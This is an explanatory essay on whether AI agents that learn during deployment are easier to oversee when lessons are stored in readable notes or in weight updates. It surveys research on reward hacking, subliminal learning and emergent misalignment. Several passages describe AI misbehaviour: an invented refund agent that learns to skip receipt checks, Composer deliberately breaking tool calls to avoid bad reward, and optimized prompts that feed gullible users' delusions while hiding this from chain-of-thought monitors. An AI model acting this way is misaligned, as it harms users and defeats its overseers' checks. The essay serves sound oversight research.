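# Readable text memory and opaque weight changes: which kind of AI learning is easier to oversee

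## Two places where a deployed AI system keeps what it learns

Continual learning is learning that continues after an AI system is released, while people are using it. Language models did little of this for most of their history. A company trained and released a model, which then stayed the same until the next version. That is changing, and a system that learns during use has to store what it learns somewhere. It can write notes or files in ordinary language and read them later, or its developer can train the lessons into its weights, the numbers inside its neural network that determine how it behaves.

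A deployed AI system can store what it learns in a notes file, which anyone can open and read, or in its weights, which are several billion numbers and can't be read this way. Where it stores a lesson affects how well the people responsible for the system can check what it has learned, find out where that came from, and remove it if they don't like it.

### Weights, context windows and sessions

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability that each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary comes next. The model produces a reply by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. How it processes text depends on its weights, also called parameters. Training sets these weights by running the model on examples, measuring how far the output falls short of what the developer wants, and adjusting the weights slightly in the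 direction that would have improved the output. A weight update is any such change, whether it comes from fine-tuning on new examples, reinforcement learning (training on rewards for good outcomes) or learning during use.

The context window is the text that the model can take into account at one time. It holds the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and any files or web pages that the surrounding software has added. An agent is a model run in a loop by software that lets it use tools, for example to look up an order or issue a payment. A session is one run of an agent with its own context window. The window is lost when the session ends, so an agent with no memory starts each session without anything it learned in earlier ones.

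Text memory fills this gap. It consists of notes, files, written procedures (often called skills) or other stored records in natural language, which persist between sessions and are loaded into the context window when the agent needs them. A short file can be loaded whole, but a large store can't, so the system has to select which entries to load for a given task. This step is called retrieval. It may involve a keyword search, the agent opening a file by name, or software looking for stored passages that resemble the task.

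### One lesson, learned twice

In an invented example, a shop has an agent that handles refunds. Over a few months it completes 1,000 sessions, each with one customer. Its instructions require a receipt before it pays. In session 400, a customer without a receipt mentions a lawyer. The agent pays anyway, the customer leaves a top rating, and the ticket closes in two minutes. The agent learns from this to skip the receipt check for customers who mention a lawyer. Nobody at the shop asked for that rule, and anyone who discovers it can collect refunds for goods they never bought.

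Suppose the agent keeps notes in a file, and at the end of session 400 it adds a line: "If the customer mentions a lawyer, refund at once and don't ask for the receipt." Session 401 starts with an empty context window, and the software copies the file into it. When a later customer writes that their lawyer will be in touch, the model computes its reply from text that includes this line, which makes a refund more likely. The weights haven't changed since release. If someone deletes the line, and the agent hasn't copied it anywhere else, the next session starts without the rule.

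Suppose instead that the supplier retrains the agent on its own conversations. Software turns the top rating and the quick close into a reward. A training run takes session 400 and a batch of other sessions and adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded replies more probable. Paying the customer with the lawyer was one of those replies. The supplier puts the new weights into service, and from session 401 the agent tends to skip the check. (One conversation would barely change a large model's weights, so a real batch would need many like it. The example uses one for simplicity.) A reviewer can't find the lesson in a line of text, because it exists as small differences in a very large number of weights. Those weights also affect everything else the model does.

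These are the notes version and the weights version of the same refund agent. They may behave identically in front of a customer.

### From frozen systems to moving weights

In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues sort AI systems by where adaptation happens. The first category is the frozen system, which treats every query independently. With in-context learning, information builds up over the turns of one session, affects the replies, and disappears when the session ends. With storage-based learning, the system can write to an external store and use it in later sessions, while its weights stay fixed. With parameter-based learning, the weights themselves change in response to experience after release. The notes version of the refund agent is storage-based and the weights version is parameter-based, and both also learn in context during each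 conversation. The classification leaves out one-off fine-tuning by a user and new versions from the developer, because neither is continuous adaptation to experience.

The same paper has a compact way of writing this down. Let z be the internal state of the system at some moment and x the input that it receives. The system draws its output from the distribution

p(· | z, x)

where the dot stands for all the outputs that the system could produce. In a frozen system z never changes, so the distribution depends on x alone. In a system that learns, the same question can get a different distribution of answers in March and in June.

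Since z can contain both memories and weights, it helps to pull them apart. Write θ₀ for the weights at release, M₄₀₀ for the notes file after session 400, and R(M₄₀₀, x) for the entries that retrieval selects for input x. Leaving aside the conversation in progress, the notes version draws its replies in session 401 from

p(· | θ₀, R(M₄₀₀, x), x)

and the weights version draws them from

p(· | θ₄₀₀, x)

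In the notes version, everything the agent has learned since release is in the file M₄₀₀, provided that the software around the model hasn't changed. An overseer who has the file still may not know what the agent will do, because the effect of a note depends on how θ₀ responds to it, and θ₀ remains opaque. In the weights version, what the agent has learned is the difference between θ₄₀₀ and θ₀. The developer can store that difference and subtract it from θ₄₀₀, but can't read it.

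Updating the weights affects more than readability. A developer's pre-release tests describe θ₀. The notes version still runs on θ₀, with something added to its input, but the weights version runs on weights that didn't exist when the tests took place. This is part of why Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to test the path that a learning system takes rather than a single snapshot. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* also points out that the training which makes a model refuse harmful requests is stored in the same weights that continual learning updates, with no barrier between the two. Neural networks tend to overwrite old knowledge as they learn new things, which is called catastrophic forgetting, and a model that can lose old skills this way could lose its safety training too. This argument is based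 on how the networks work and doesn't establish how often the loss would happen. A line in a notes file can lead the model to ignore its safety training for as long as the line is there, but it can't overwrite that training.

*Continual Learning in Token Space* describes an agent in similar terms, as a pair (θ, C) of model and context, and treats continual learning as the attempt to keep the average loss low over a series of N tasks:

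L = (1/N) Σ ℓ((Cᵢ, θᵢ), Tᵢ)

Here Tᵢ is the i-th task, and ℓ measures how badly the agent does on it with the context and weights it has at that point. A lower loss counts the same whether it comes from better text or better weights, so a developer who looks only at L has no reason to prefer readable text. Anyone who wants readable learning has to make it a separate requirement.

### The ground between a text file and a weight update

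AI learning can fall between fully readable and fully opaque. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third post in a 2026 series on continual learning by the AI safety research group Aether, treats the differences between legible and inscrutable learning as matters of degree. Elsewhere, the series names four axes along which a memory can be easier or harder to inspect. Storage is whether the memory exists as natural language or numbers. Retrieval is whether a person can see how the system selected that memory. Modularity is whether the memory can be separated from the main model in one piece. Usage is whether the model reasons in words about a retrieved memory, or whether the memory can affect the network's computation without appearing in the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts).

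A vector database usually stores ordinary passages of text, each with an embedding, which is a list of numbers computed so that passages about similar things get similar lists. To retrieve passages, the system finds the embeddings closest to that of the current task. Other designs store activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes while processing its input, instead of text. One method trains a fixed-size block of activations for each document, so that the model responds as if the whole document were in its context window. An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay unchanged.

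| | Storage | Retrieval | Modularity | Usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory file | Natural language | Visible: the file loads whole, or the agent opens it | High: a person can delete one line | Through the context window, so the model can discuss it in words |
| Vector database | Natural language, plus embeddings for the search | Harder to follow: closeness between lists of numbers | High: separate entries | As for a memory file |
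| Stored activations | Numbers | Software loads a block, and the choice may or may not be easy to follow | Fairly high: whole blocks come off | Directly inside the network |
| Adapter | Extra weights | No selection step if it is always attached | Comes off as a whole, not lesson by lesson | Directly inside the network |
| Full weight update | Changes across the main weights | No selection step | Low: going back means an earlier checkpoint | Directly inside the network |

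(A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one moment.)

The axes can vary independently. An adapter is about as unreadable as a full weight update, yet the developer can remove it in one step. A vector database can hold clear sentences and still give an overseer no clear way to tell why one was retrieved on one day and not the next. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that some systems also learn by updating their search index over time, and they count this as partly parameter-based. In the refund agent, such an update could make the lawyer note surface for more and more customers without any change to the file's text.

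Even with the memory file, where the model can discuss a note in words, the model may follow the note without ever mentioning it.

Aether also distinguishes bounded updates from unbounded ones, which let an agent drift arbitrarily far from the checkpoint that was extensively tested before release. The notes version of the refund agent is bounded to some extent, because its weights don't change and only so much text fits into a context window, though a long enough set of notes could still make it a rather different agent. The weights version is unbounded if the supplier retrains all the weights after every batch with no cap on the total change. A developer could limit the drift, for instance by confining the learning to a small adapter or by handing the conversation back to the original model whenever the updated model's predictions differ too much from the original's.

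Boundedness and readability are also separate properties. The small adapter, for example, is bounded but unreadable. In its post, Aether allows that some weight updates might be interpretable. It worries mainly about agents whose updates are both unbounded and inscrutable, and it hopes that companies won't release unbounded agents to the general public.

### What products do now

Coding agents offer the clearest examples of text memory. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, part of the documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, describes two kinds of file that carry knowledge into each new context window. The user writes one kind, called CLAUDE.md, which holds standing instructions for a project. Claude writes the other, called auto memory, which is on by default and collects information such as build commands, debugging insights and the user's preferences. The first 200 lines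 or 25 kilobytes of its index file load at the start of every session, and the agent opens more detailed files when it needs them. All of these files are plain text that the user can read, edit or delete. Anthropic warns that Claude treats them as context, not enforced settings, so it may not follow them strictly. If two rules conflict, Claude may pick one arbitrarily.

ChatGPT's memory is less like a notebook than Claude Code's, because users read an account of the memory rather than the memory itself. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, it can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. Thurrott's *OpenAI is Improving How ChatGPT's Memory Works* (2026) reported in June that a new version was starting to curate memories automatically in the background and produce a summary that users can review.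 OpenAI describes this summary as a high-level view that may leave out details. A list of sources can also appear under a reply, but it may not show every factor that shaped the reply.

Neither company describes memory as a change to the model's weights. But OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user has left the relevant setting on, so what a person tells ChatGPT can help shape the weights of a later model through ordinary training. OpenAI excludes business, enterprise and education workspaces from this training by default.

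Composer, the coding model of the software company Cursor, is the clearest exception to the rule that a deployed model's weights stay fixed. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a loop that collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint, turns the users' responses into rewards, and uses the rewards to adjust all the weights. Cursor runs the updated model through its test suites and deploys it if there is no significant regression. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison between versions of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits survived in the user's code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Every user of the model gets the same new weights, whereas Claude Code's notes on a project stay on one machine.

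Composer is a borderline case in the distinction that Pacchiardi and colleagues draw between continual learning and new releases. Each checkpoint is technically a release and is tested first. But Cursor releases several a day, using users' reactions as the training signal, so the process resembles learning from use far more than a yearly model launch. Composer has also learned lessons much like the refund agent's. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which the model had called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make broken calls on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, to avoid the bad reward.

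Smaller firms are selling the same idea. Inc. Russia, a business news outlet, describes a start-up called Trajectory. Its customers connect an openly available model to their applications and gather data on how well it works, and Trajectory's platform then retrains the model automatically. One customer, the legal AI company Harvey, uses the platform to teach models the finer points of contract analysis.

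Models that rewrite themselves are still at the research stage. *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (The Rio Times, 2026) describes a November preprint in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them without any training run. The best edit raised its accuracy on held-out maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. However, the model ended five of the eight sessions in the main protocol by withdrawing its edit, and the three smaller models either made no edit or broke themselves. The newspaper found no independent replication. Earlier in 2026, Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* judged that experimental models which learn continually were nowhere near the scale of a consumer product, and named catastrophic forgetting as a persistent obstacle. Composer doesn't really contradict that, since its loop retrains in large batches and checks each result before anyone uses it.

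For now, deployed AI systems usually keep what they learn in text. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) observes that the field largely frames continual learning as managing context, although whether text can match weight updates on performance is in dispute.

### The case for readable memory, and the overseer's jobs

Caleb Biddulph, a researcher who works on prompt optimisation (improving a model's score by rewriting its instructions while its weights stay fixed), made the oversight argument for text memory before Aether's series did. He pointed out that Claude Code already learns continually, if not very well, and stores its memories as English prompts, so people can read them to check whether it has learned anything objectionable. He compared this with the chain of thought, where safety researchers broadly agree that reasoning in words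 is preferable to reasoning in internal numbers because an overseer can check the words. Biddulph thought that readable memory deserved the same protection and was getting less attention. He acknowledged that innocent-looking text could contain hidden messages, but considered this unlikely for now.

Besides safety, he gave practical reasons for using text. It is easier to debug, it needs no new architecture, and a company can carry it over to its next model, where stored vectors might be useless. *Continual Learning in Token Space* makes much the same points and adds that developers can compare versions of a text memory, roll it back or branch it, as they can with any other document.

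Aether would like agents to store persistent memories in natural language, reason in words when they use them, and write new ones only through explicit tool calls, with people free to edit anything. It expects real systems to mix text and weights, and favors designs that shift the mix toward text.

How useful this is depends on what an overseer has to do. The overseer is whoever is responsible for the agent, perhaps an engineer at the shop, a safety team at the supplier or an outside auditor. Suppose the overseer first inspects the refund agent after session 1,000, when the lawyer rule has been in force for 600 sessions. They need to read what the agent has learned and trace the rule to session 400 and the customer who prompted it. To correct the rule, they have to get the agent to ask for receipts again. Undoing it is a larger job, because the agent may have built other habits on it. They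 then have to test the repaired agent before it issues refunds again.

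## Reading an agent's notes, and checking that they explain what it does

An overseer who arrives after session 1,000 can open the file that the notes version of the refund agent keeps. The lawyer rule is one line among a great many, so the overseer needs a way to find it. They also need to know how far the file explains the agent's behaviour, since the agent may ignore some of the rules in the file and have habits that aren't written there.

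### Finding the bad line

If the software saves a date or session number with each entry, a reviewer can start by listing the entries the agent has written since the last review. The reviewer then compares the current file with the copy from that review, using the kind of tool that shows programmers what changed between two versions of a program. This comparison also shows deletions, which the list of new entries leaves out. Suppose the shop had put "always ask for a receipt" in the file and the agent removed it. The agent might start paying out without receipts, and the list of new entries would be empty. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) mentions a real incident of this type, in which corrupted labels caused prompt optimisation to remove correct compliance rules.

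Comparing versions of an agent's notes works best when the agent changes a few lines at a time. If it tidies the notes by rewriting the whole file, nearly every line shows up as changed, and the comparison saves the reviewer no work.

The reviewer reads the new or changed entries, or has another model screen them and pass the doubtful ones to a person. In the refund agent's file, "the returns portal is down on Sundays" is a fact someone can check. The lawyer line is a conditional rule that switches off a safeguard, so it deserves a much closer look. Wahi notes that one added line can alter a model's behaviour substantially, while a long addition may have little effect.

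Some bad entries look like perfectly good advice. Wahi describes a production system in which an AI judge scored the reasons that a model gave for its findings. One change to the prompt raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%, because the model had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary. It was no more precise at identifying defects than before. A reviewer who didn't know what the judge rewarded could easily have taken this change for a tip on style. (Harmless-looking notes can also distort how an agent uses its tools, as the section on errors describes.)

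Reading everything soon becomes impractical. Take a store of 2 million words and a reviewer who reads 250 words a minute, both figures being assumptions for the sake of the arithmetic:

2,000,000 ÷ 250 = 8,000 minutes ≈ 133 hours

That is more than three working weeks, and the agent keeps writing in the meantime. Reading only the changes takes much less time. If the refund agent adds 20 words per session, 1,000 sessions produce 20,000 words, which take 80 minutes to read.

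A screening model can reduce the load for a large store, at a price. Suppose that the 2 million words consist of 10,000 notes of 200 words each, and that 10 of these notes are bad. The screen catches 90% of bad notes and wrongly flags 1% of good ones (again, these rates are assumptions):

bad notes flagged: 0.90 × 10 = 9

good notes flagged: 0.01 × 9,990 ≈ 100

The reviewer gets about 109 notes, so reading takes around an hour and a half instead of 133 hours. Only about one in twelve is bad. One bad note gets through, and if it is the lawyer line, the shop is no better off than before.

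The screen raises so many false alarms mainly because bad notes are so rare. Even a screen that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of good notes would produce about 10 false alarms for its 9 hits. The calculation also assumes the screen can judge each note by itself. If the agent spreads a lesson over several notes that are each harmless alone, detection could be far below 90%. The section on unwanted goals covers a memory auditor that researchers have built and tested.

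A filter can also check an entry before it is saved to the file. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that if an agent stores its learning as text, a filter can check what the agent retained as well as the material it learned from. For the weights version of the refund agent, a filter could check the conversations in a training batch, but it couldn't read what the agent learned from them.

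### Does a bad lesson show up in the text?

This procedure assumes that a bad lesson will appear in the text in words a reader would recognise. Biddulph and Carroll tested a version of this assumption in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (2026). They studied reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the intended task. Composer's deliberately broken tool calls and the refund agent's habit of buying good ratings with the shop's money are both examples.

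When reinforcement learning teaches a model to hack, the strategy goes into the weights. A popular way to catch it is to monitor the chain of thought, but Biddulph and Carroll say the model may not write out any reasoning, or may drift into nonsense. It may also make a quick decision without putting it into words, which they expect more in chat than in coding, where a hack usually takes some planning. Monitoring only covers reasoning about tasks that have come up, so it can miss a hack that appears on rare inputs. Even when it catches a hack, nobody can edit the strategy out of the weights while keeping the useful things the model learned alongside it.

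They therefore made the learning go through text, with a prompt optimiser called GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto). *GEPA*, the paper that introduced it, argues that language models can often learn more from reflecting in words on what went wrong than from the bare numerical rewards of reinforcement learning. As Biddulph and Carroll used it, the optimiser works roughly like this:

1. Start with a system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the context window, for an "executor" model that does the task.
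2. Run the executor on many training examples and compute a reward for each response.
3. Show the examples, responses and rewards to a second language model, the "optimizer", which proposes a better system prompt.
4. Repeat, keeping the prompts that score best.

The executor's weights never change, so any improvement has to come from the prompt.

Biddulph and Carroll built three environments, each with a deliberate flaw in its reward. One of them, Hinted MMLU, uses questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice collection. Half of the questions include a hint that suggests a wrong answer. The model is rewarded for following the hint when there is one and for answering correctly otherwise.

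In Word Chain, the model builds a chain in which each pair of neighbouring words appears in a common phrase, such as ROCK, ROLL, DICE (from "rock and roll" and "roll the dice"). It then has to criticise the chain. Another language model reads the criticism when grading the result, so the model can lose points by admitting to a weak link and does better by insisting that its work is correct.

Targeted Sycophancy is the most similar to the refund agent. Simulated users ask about ideas that are wrong or speculative. Each user comes with "memories" of past conversations, which show that the user either followed AI advice uncritically or tended to check it. The reward favors agreeing only with the trusting users, which gives the model an incentive to judge how gullible each user is and encourage the delusions of the most gullible.

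Biddulph and Carroll compared models running on GEPA's prompts with models trained by reinforcement learning, across a range of hacking rates. They checked whether the GEPA prompts described the hack and whether the trained models mentioned it in their chain of thought. Among prompts that led to frequent hacking, "a significant majority" described the hack. Trained models that hacked about as often mentioned it less consistently. This was true in all three environments.

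One of the optimised prompts for Targeted Sycophancy shows how plain the text can be. It tells the executor to scan the memory for how the user generally handles information. A user who consults professionals or cross-checks facts is a "Skeptic", and the executor should debunk their suspicion. A user who acts on advice without reviewing it is a "Believer", and the executor should treat their suspicion as true and cite things like covert surveillance or quantum mechanics. The prompt also suggests recommending therapy to Skeptics and encryption to Believers. The models trained by reinforcement learning, by contrast, only sometimes admitted in their chain of thought that they didn't share the user's belief. They very rarely mentioned that they were treating users differently according to how trusting they were.

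This comparison somewhat favours the prompts. Biddulph and Carroll acknowledge that they chose environments where a model can hack without reasoning about it first. In a coding task where the hack takes several steps of planning, the chain of thought would probably do better. The prompt is also a single document that applies to every case, while a chain of thought only has to deal with one. But this has an advantage for an overseer, who can read the prompt once, before anyone uses the model.

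### Taking the hack out again

Biddulph and Carroll then used a language model to remove the parts of the optimised prompts that described the hack, a step they call sanitization. Afterwards, the hacking rate and the reward that the optimiser had been maximising generally fell, while the true reward, which measures what the designers wanted, generally rose. The prompts had contained useful advice, such as how to find the best answer, alongside instructions for exploiting the flaw, and the editing left that advice in place.

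Biddulph and Carroll also have a method for shortening a prompt by automatically removing instructions that don't contribute to the reward. The Targeted Sycophancy prompt had many of these, including detailed rules about bold text and paragraph structure. Removing them makes the important part easier to find. Biddulph and Carroll think a person could also inspect the prompt carefully, since an optimisation run produces only one.

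Sanitising sometimes left what Biddulph and Carroll call remnants. The editing model would remove the main description of the hack but miss other lines that indirectly caused some hacking. In the multiple-choice environment, some hints took the form of a fake Python script that appeared to grade the answer. A prompt that called the executor "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy answers from the script more often. In Targeted Sycophancy, an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID" tended to make the executor back up users' beliefs with pseudoscience. Examples of hacked answers could also cause hacking, even without any explanation around them. In all these cases, the edit reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it. Biddulph and Carroll are fairly relaxed about this because they think a careful person would notice lines that look odd. The jargon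 line does look odd in an otherwise sober prompt, but I'd be less sure that someone would notice it on line 3,000 of a large memory store.

In two of the three environments, no optimised prompt earned as much reward as the models trained by reinforcement learning, and some strategies may be hard to put into words. Biddulph and Carroll narrowed the gap by showing GEPA sample responses from a "teacher" model that they had already trained on the same task by reinforcement learning. This helped even when they left out the teacher's chain of thought. They suggest using the method to turn some of what a trained model has learned into a readable prompt, or to find flaws in a training environment before training a model in it.

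An overseer could read every word of the final prompt and still not know how or why the optimiser arrived at it. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026) criticise GEPA and similar methods because the path from one prompt to the next is hard to interpret. Optimisation can also make a prompt worse. When they gave GEPA a defective starting prompt on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy fell from 23.81% to 13.50%.

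An agent's own notes differ from GEPA's prompts in how they are written and used. GEPA's optimizer sees the rewards and has the job of writing down what raises them, and the executor gets the complete prompt every time. The refund agent writes its notes after individual sessions, perhaps without seeing any reward, and if there are many notes, retrieval loads only a few. The experiments are good evidence that a hack learned through text tends to be visible in that text, but weaker evidence that an agent's notes will explain everything it does.

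### Memory faithfulness

Memory faithfulness is how well an agent's stored text accounts for what the agent does. According to *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, Ben Rank and Maksym Andriushchenko have argued that memory faithfulness and memory monitoring are likely to become research topics in their own right. Researchers already ask whether a chain of thought reflects how a model reached its answer, and an overseer can ask much the same about an agent's notes.

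The notes file is only one influence on a reply. The weights may already make some behaviour more likely, retrieval may return unexpected entries, and the model may use those entries in ways a reader wouldn't expect from the text.

If the refund agent had given in to angry customers since its release, it would have no reason to write this down, because it never had to learn it. Biddulph and Carroll ran into this problem in an early version of Word Chain. They had asked the executor to judge its phrases "with a ruthlessly critical eye", but it often wrote no criticism at all, even before any optimisation. They fixed the environment by demanding as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid. An optimised prompt won't necessarily mention a hack that the model already uses, and a rule missing from a notes file shows at most that the agent didn't record learning it.

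*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) tests whether text can capture a trait hidden in data. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from training data that doesn't visibly contain it. The researchers told a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. Fine-tuning another copy of the model on these numbers can give it the same preference. Hu and colleagues instead kept the weights fixed and searched for the system prompt that would make the model most likely to produce the same numbers.

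One method they tried, similar to GEPA, had a language model propose prompts over many rounds while seeing examples of the data and the scores of earlier prompts. In 20 runs, it never named the animal. One of its prompts described "a strict numeric puzzle solver", which is a reasonable summary of what a person would see in the data. Their own method, SALVE, named the animal in 18 of 20 runs. It first fits a block of numbers that stands in for the system prompt, then has the same model put the block into words, and keeps the sentences that best predict the data.

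These results suggest that text does not easily carry hidden traits past a reader. With the language model's prompts, the executor named the target animal as its favourite 9% of the time, compared with 4% with an empty prompt and 98% with the teacher's original prompt. The language model's prompts didn't mention the trait, but they mostly didn't pass it on either. That is fairly reassuring for someone overseeing an agent that learns through notes. It is a problem for anyone who hopes to explain a trained model by having a language model describe its outputs, because the description may leave out the traits that were hard to see.

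Retrieval also makes text memory harder to oversee. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, finds that text logs offer some transparency, but that users and developers still lack tools to trace which memories an agent retrieved, how they influenced its output, and whether it misused them. If the refund agent's store is large, the agent could go months without loading the lawyer line into its context window. It could also load the line for a customer who mentions that she works at a law firm. A log of the entries loaded in each session would show which of these happened, but not what the model did with the entries.

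A model may ignore its notes, as Anthropic warns of Claude Code's memory files, so a note telling an agent to be more careful may have no effect. It is harder to notice when a model acts on its notes without saying so. In Targeted Sycophancy, the models trained by reinforcement learning adjusted their answers to how trusting each user seemed from the memories in their context, but their chain of thought very rarely mentioned this evidence. Their training had pushed them towards this, so the result doesn't show how often an ordinary agent does the same. It does show that someone who reads both the memory and the chain of thought can still miss that the memory influenced the answer.

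### Deleting a note to see what changes

An overseer can find out what a note does by removing it and running the agent again on the same input. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (2026) turns this into a systematic test. In one example, an agent has stored the record "Emma lives in Chicago." The test is to delete the record and then ask the agent where Emma lives. If no other record of her residence remains, the agent should have no answer. If it still answers "Chicago," it must be getting that from somewhere else, perhaps a copy that the deletion missed.

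The same paper includes a control in which an unrelated record is changed, the relevant record is confirmed to be untouched, and the question is asked again. The correct answer stays the same, so if the agent's use of its memory changes, something has gone wrong. Without this control, an overseer who deletes a note and sees different behaviour can't be sure that the note's content was responsible, because any change to the memory might have had the same effect.

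For the refund agent, the overseer could write 50 messages from customers who have no receipt and mention a lawyer, and run them against different versions of the file. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

| Notes file | Refunds without a receipt, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Complete | 45 |
| Lawyer line deleted | 6 |
| Note about opening hours changed | 44 |
| Empty | 5 |

The lawyer line would account for nearly all of the problem. The few refunds that remain with an empty file would have to come from the weights or from the other instructions. If deleting the line had only reduced the number of refunds to 40, the overseer would have to look for a second note with the same effect, or for lines like the remnants that Biddulph and Carroll found. Language models pick their words partly at random, so the overseer would need repeated runs to tell whether a small difference,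 such as 45 against 44, is real.

How much a note matters depends on the model that reads it. *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that answered multiple-choice questions using an external memory. The researchers altered the memory and compared the answers before and after. Even simple changes significantly affected the answers, but the size of the effect varied widely with the language model and the subject. If the supplier of the refund agent switches to a new model, a note that had little effect under the old one may start to matter, so the overseer has to rerun the deletion tests.

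A test on one set of messages also misses slower effects, because an agent's notes influence its actions, which then influence the notes it writes next. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) studies these effects in controlled experiments on three agents, varying the rules for adding and deleting entries and tracking the agents' behaviour over the long term. Such experiments take far more work than the simple test of deleting one line. Even that test takes too much work to run on every note in a store of 10,000, so an overseer would probably save it for notes that a screen or a reader has picked out.

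### Who can open the file

All of this depends on access to the notes, which four groups might want: the users who talk to the agent, the operator who deploys it, the developer who supplies it, and outside auditors. For the refund agent, these are the shop's customers, the shop, the supplier, and any auditor the shop or a regulator brings in.

In Claude Code, the user has the most complete view of the agent's notes, and can keep old versions and compare them without a special tool from Anthropic. Whoever runs the model receives the text of a note each time the agent loads it, but an outsider who wants to see the whole collection has to ask the user.

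ChatGPT's users can check less, because both the summary and the list of sources may be incomplete. A user could save the summary each month and compare the copies, but changes in the summary may not match changes in the underlying memory. A full check would need OpenAI's cooperation.

Letting users read the notes about themselves is a good way to check whether the notes are true, but a less good way to find out what the system does with them. In Targeted Sycophancy, a user who read their own memories would find an accurate record that they had followed some advice without checking it. The instruction to feed such people's delusions was in the system prompt, which users of a commercial product often can't see. Only someone with access to both could connect the record to the instruction.

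The refund agent has the opposite problem, because its customers shouldn't read the notes. The file may contain other customers' details, and anyone who saw the lawyer line would know how to get a free refund. The shop is better placed to read the notes than the supplier, because it knows its own refund policy and would recognise a violation, while the supplier might mistake the lawyer line for the shop's policy. But the shop can only do this if the supplier lets it see the notes themselves, with dates and earlier versions.

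An outside auditor depends on what others hand over. With a copy of the agent's notes, the auditor can screen them for suspicious rules. To check whether the notes explain the agent's behaviour, the auditor also needs the retrieval logs, the system prompt, and a way to run the agent with some of the notes removed.

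## Finding out what a weight update taught

The supplier of the weights version of the refund agent has two checkpoints, θ₀ from release and θ₄₀₀ from after the retraining, and the conversations used to retrain it. This version has no notes file that the supplier could give an auditor.

If the model has 7 billion weights, the difference between the checkpoints is a list of 7 billion numbers, which would take about 220 years to read at one per second. Reading faster wouldn't help much, because the lawyer rule is spread across a great many of those numbers.

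An adapter makes the list shorter but no clearer. The usual kind, called LoRA, leaves a weight matrix W₀ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here r is the adapter's rank, which limits how complex the change can be, and α sets the strength of the change. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, the adapter has 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

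*Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, rates storage inside the model as the weakest option for auditing and deletion. But an overseer can still learn about an update indirectly, by examining the data used to make it or comparing the checkpoints from before and after it.

### Reading the training data

A reviewer can start by reading the conversations and their rewards and listing what the training encouraged. Session 400 is in plain English, and someone who knows the shop's policy can easily spot the payment without a receipt. But the model may have learned from it to pay customers who mention lawyers, make any kind of threat, or seem impatient, and the conversation fits all three equally well.

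Models can generalise much further than that. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on subjects that the training data did not cover. Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that training on insecure code can produce a generally misaligned model, as Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports results for three later models, fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data. Each gave 1,344 answers, eight to each of 168 prompts from outside its training subject. The share of misaligned answers was 26.8% for the medical model, 34.5% for the financial model and 27.3% for the sports model. A reviewer who read the financial data would have expected bad answers to questions about money, and might not have tested anything else.

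According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the effect appears across model families and sizes, even with rank-1 adapters, and researchers still disagree about why it happens. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that a model's activations on the test prompts before the narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. This suggests that the outcome depends partly on the starting model, which a reviewer can't see in the training data. It's reasonable to worry that rewarding a refund agent for giving in to one threat makes it easier to push around elsewhere, though nobody has tested this.

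The training data in emergent misalignment at least contains something bad, but in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated in 2025, it can look entirely harmless, like the number sequences from the animal-loving teacher. Nief and colleagues ran a version in which they filtered out any answer that contained anything but three-digit numbers and separators, then fine-tuned the student on 10,000 of the remaining examples. They tested the student with 50 questions, each asked 100 times. It named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers before training, and in up to 50.4% after training on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves. The figure reached 97.9% when both the training and the test used a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT.

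The effect also occurs with ordinary prose. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), a teacher model that favored a particular animal paraphrased texts faithfully. Training a student model on the paraphrases raised its preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, even when the texts expressed dislike of the animal.

Researchers dispute how much this matters in practice. Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA. In their experiments, it was strongest at an intermediate rank, which varied by animal, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt, and the 50.4% fell to 12.9% when they tested the same model with an empty system prompt. However, Cloud and colleagues found strong and consistent effects in OpenAI's models, using a fine-tuning service whose methods aren't public, so LoRA may not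 explain every case.

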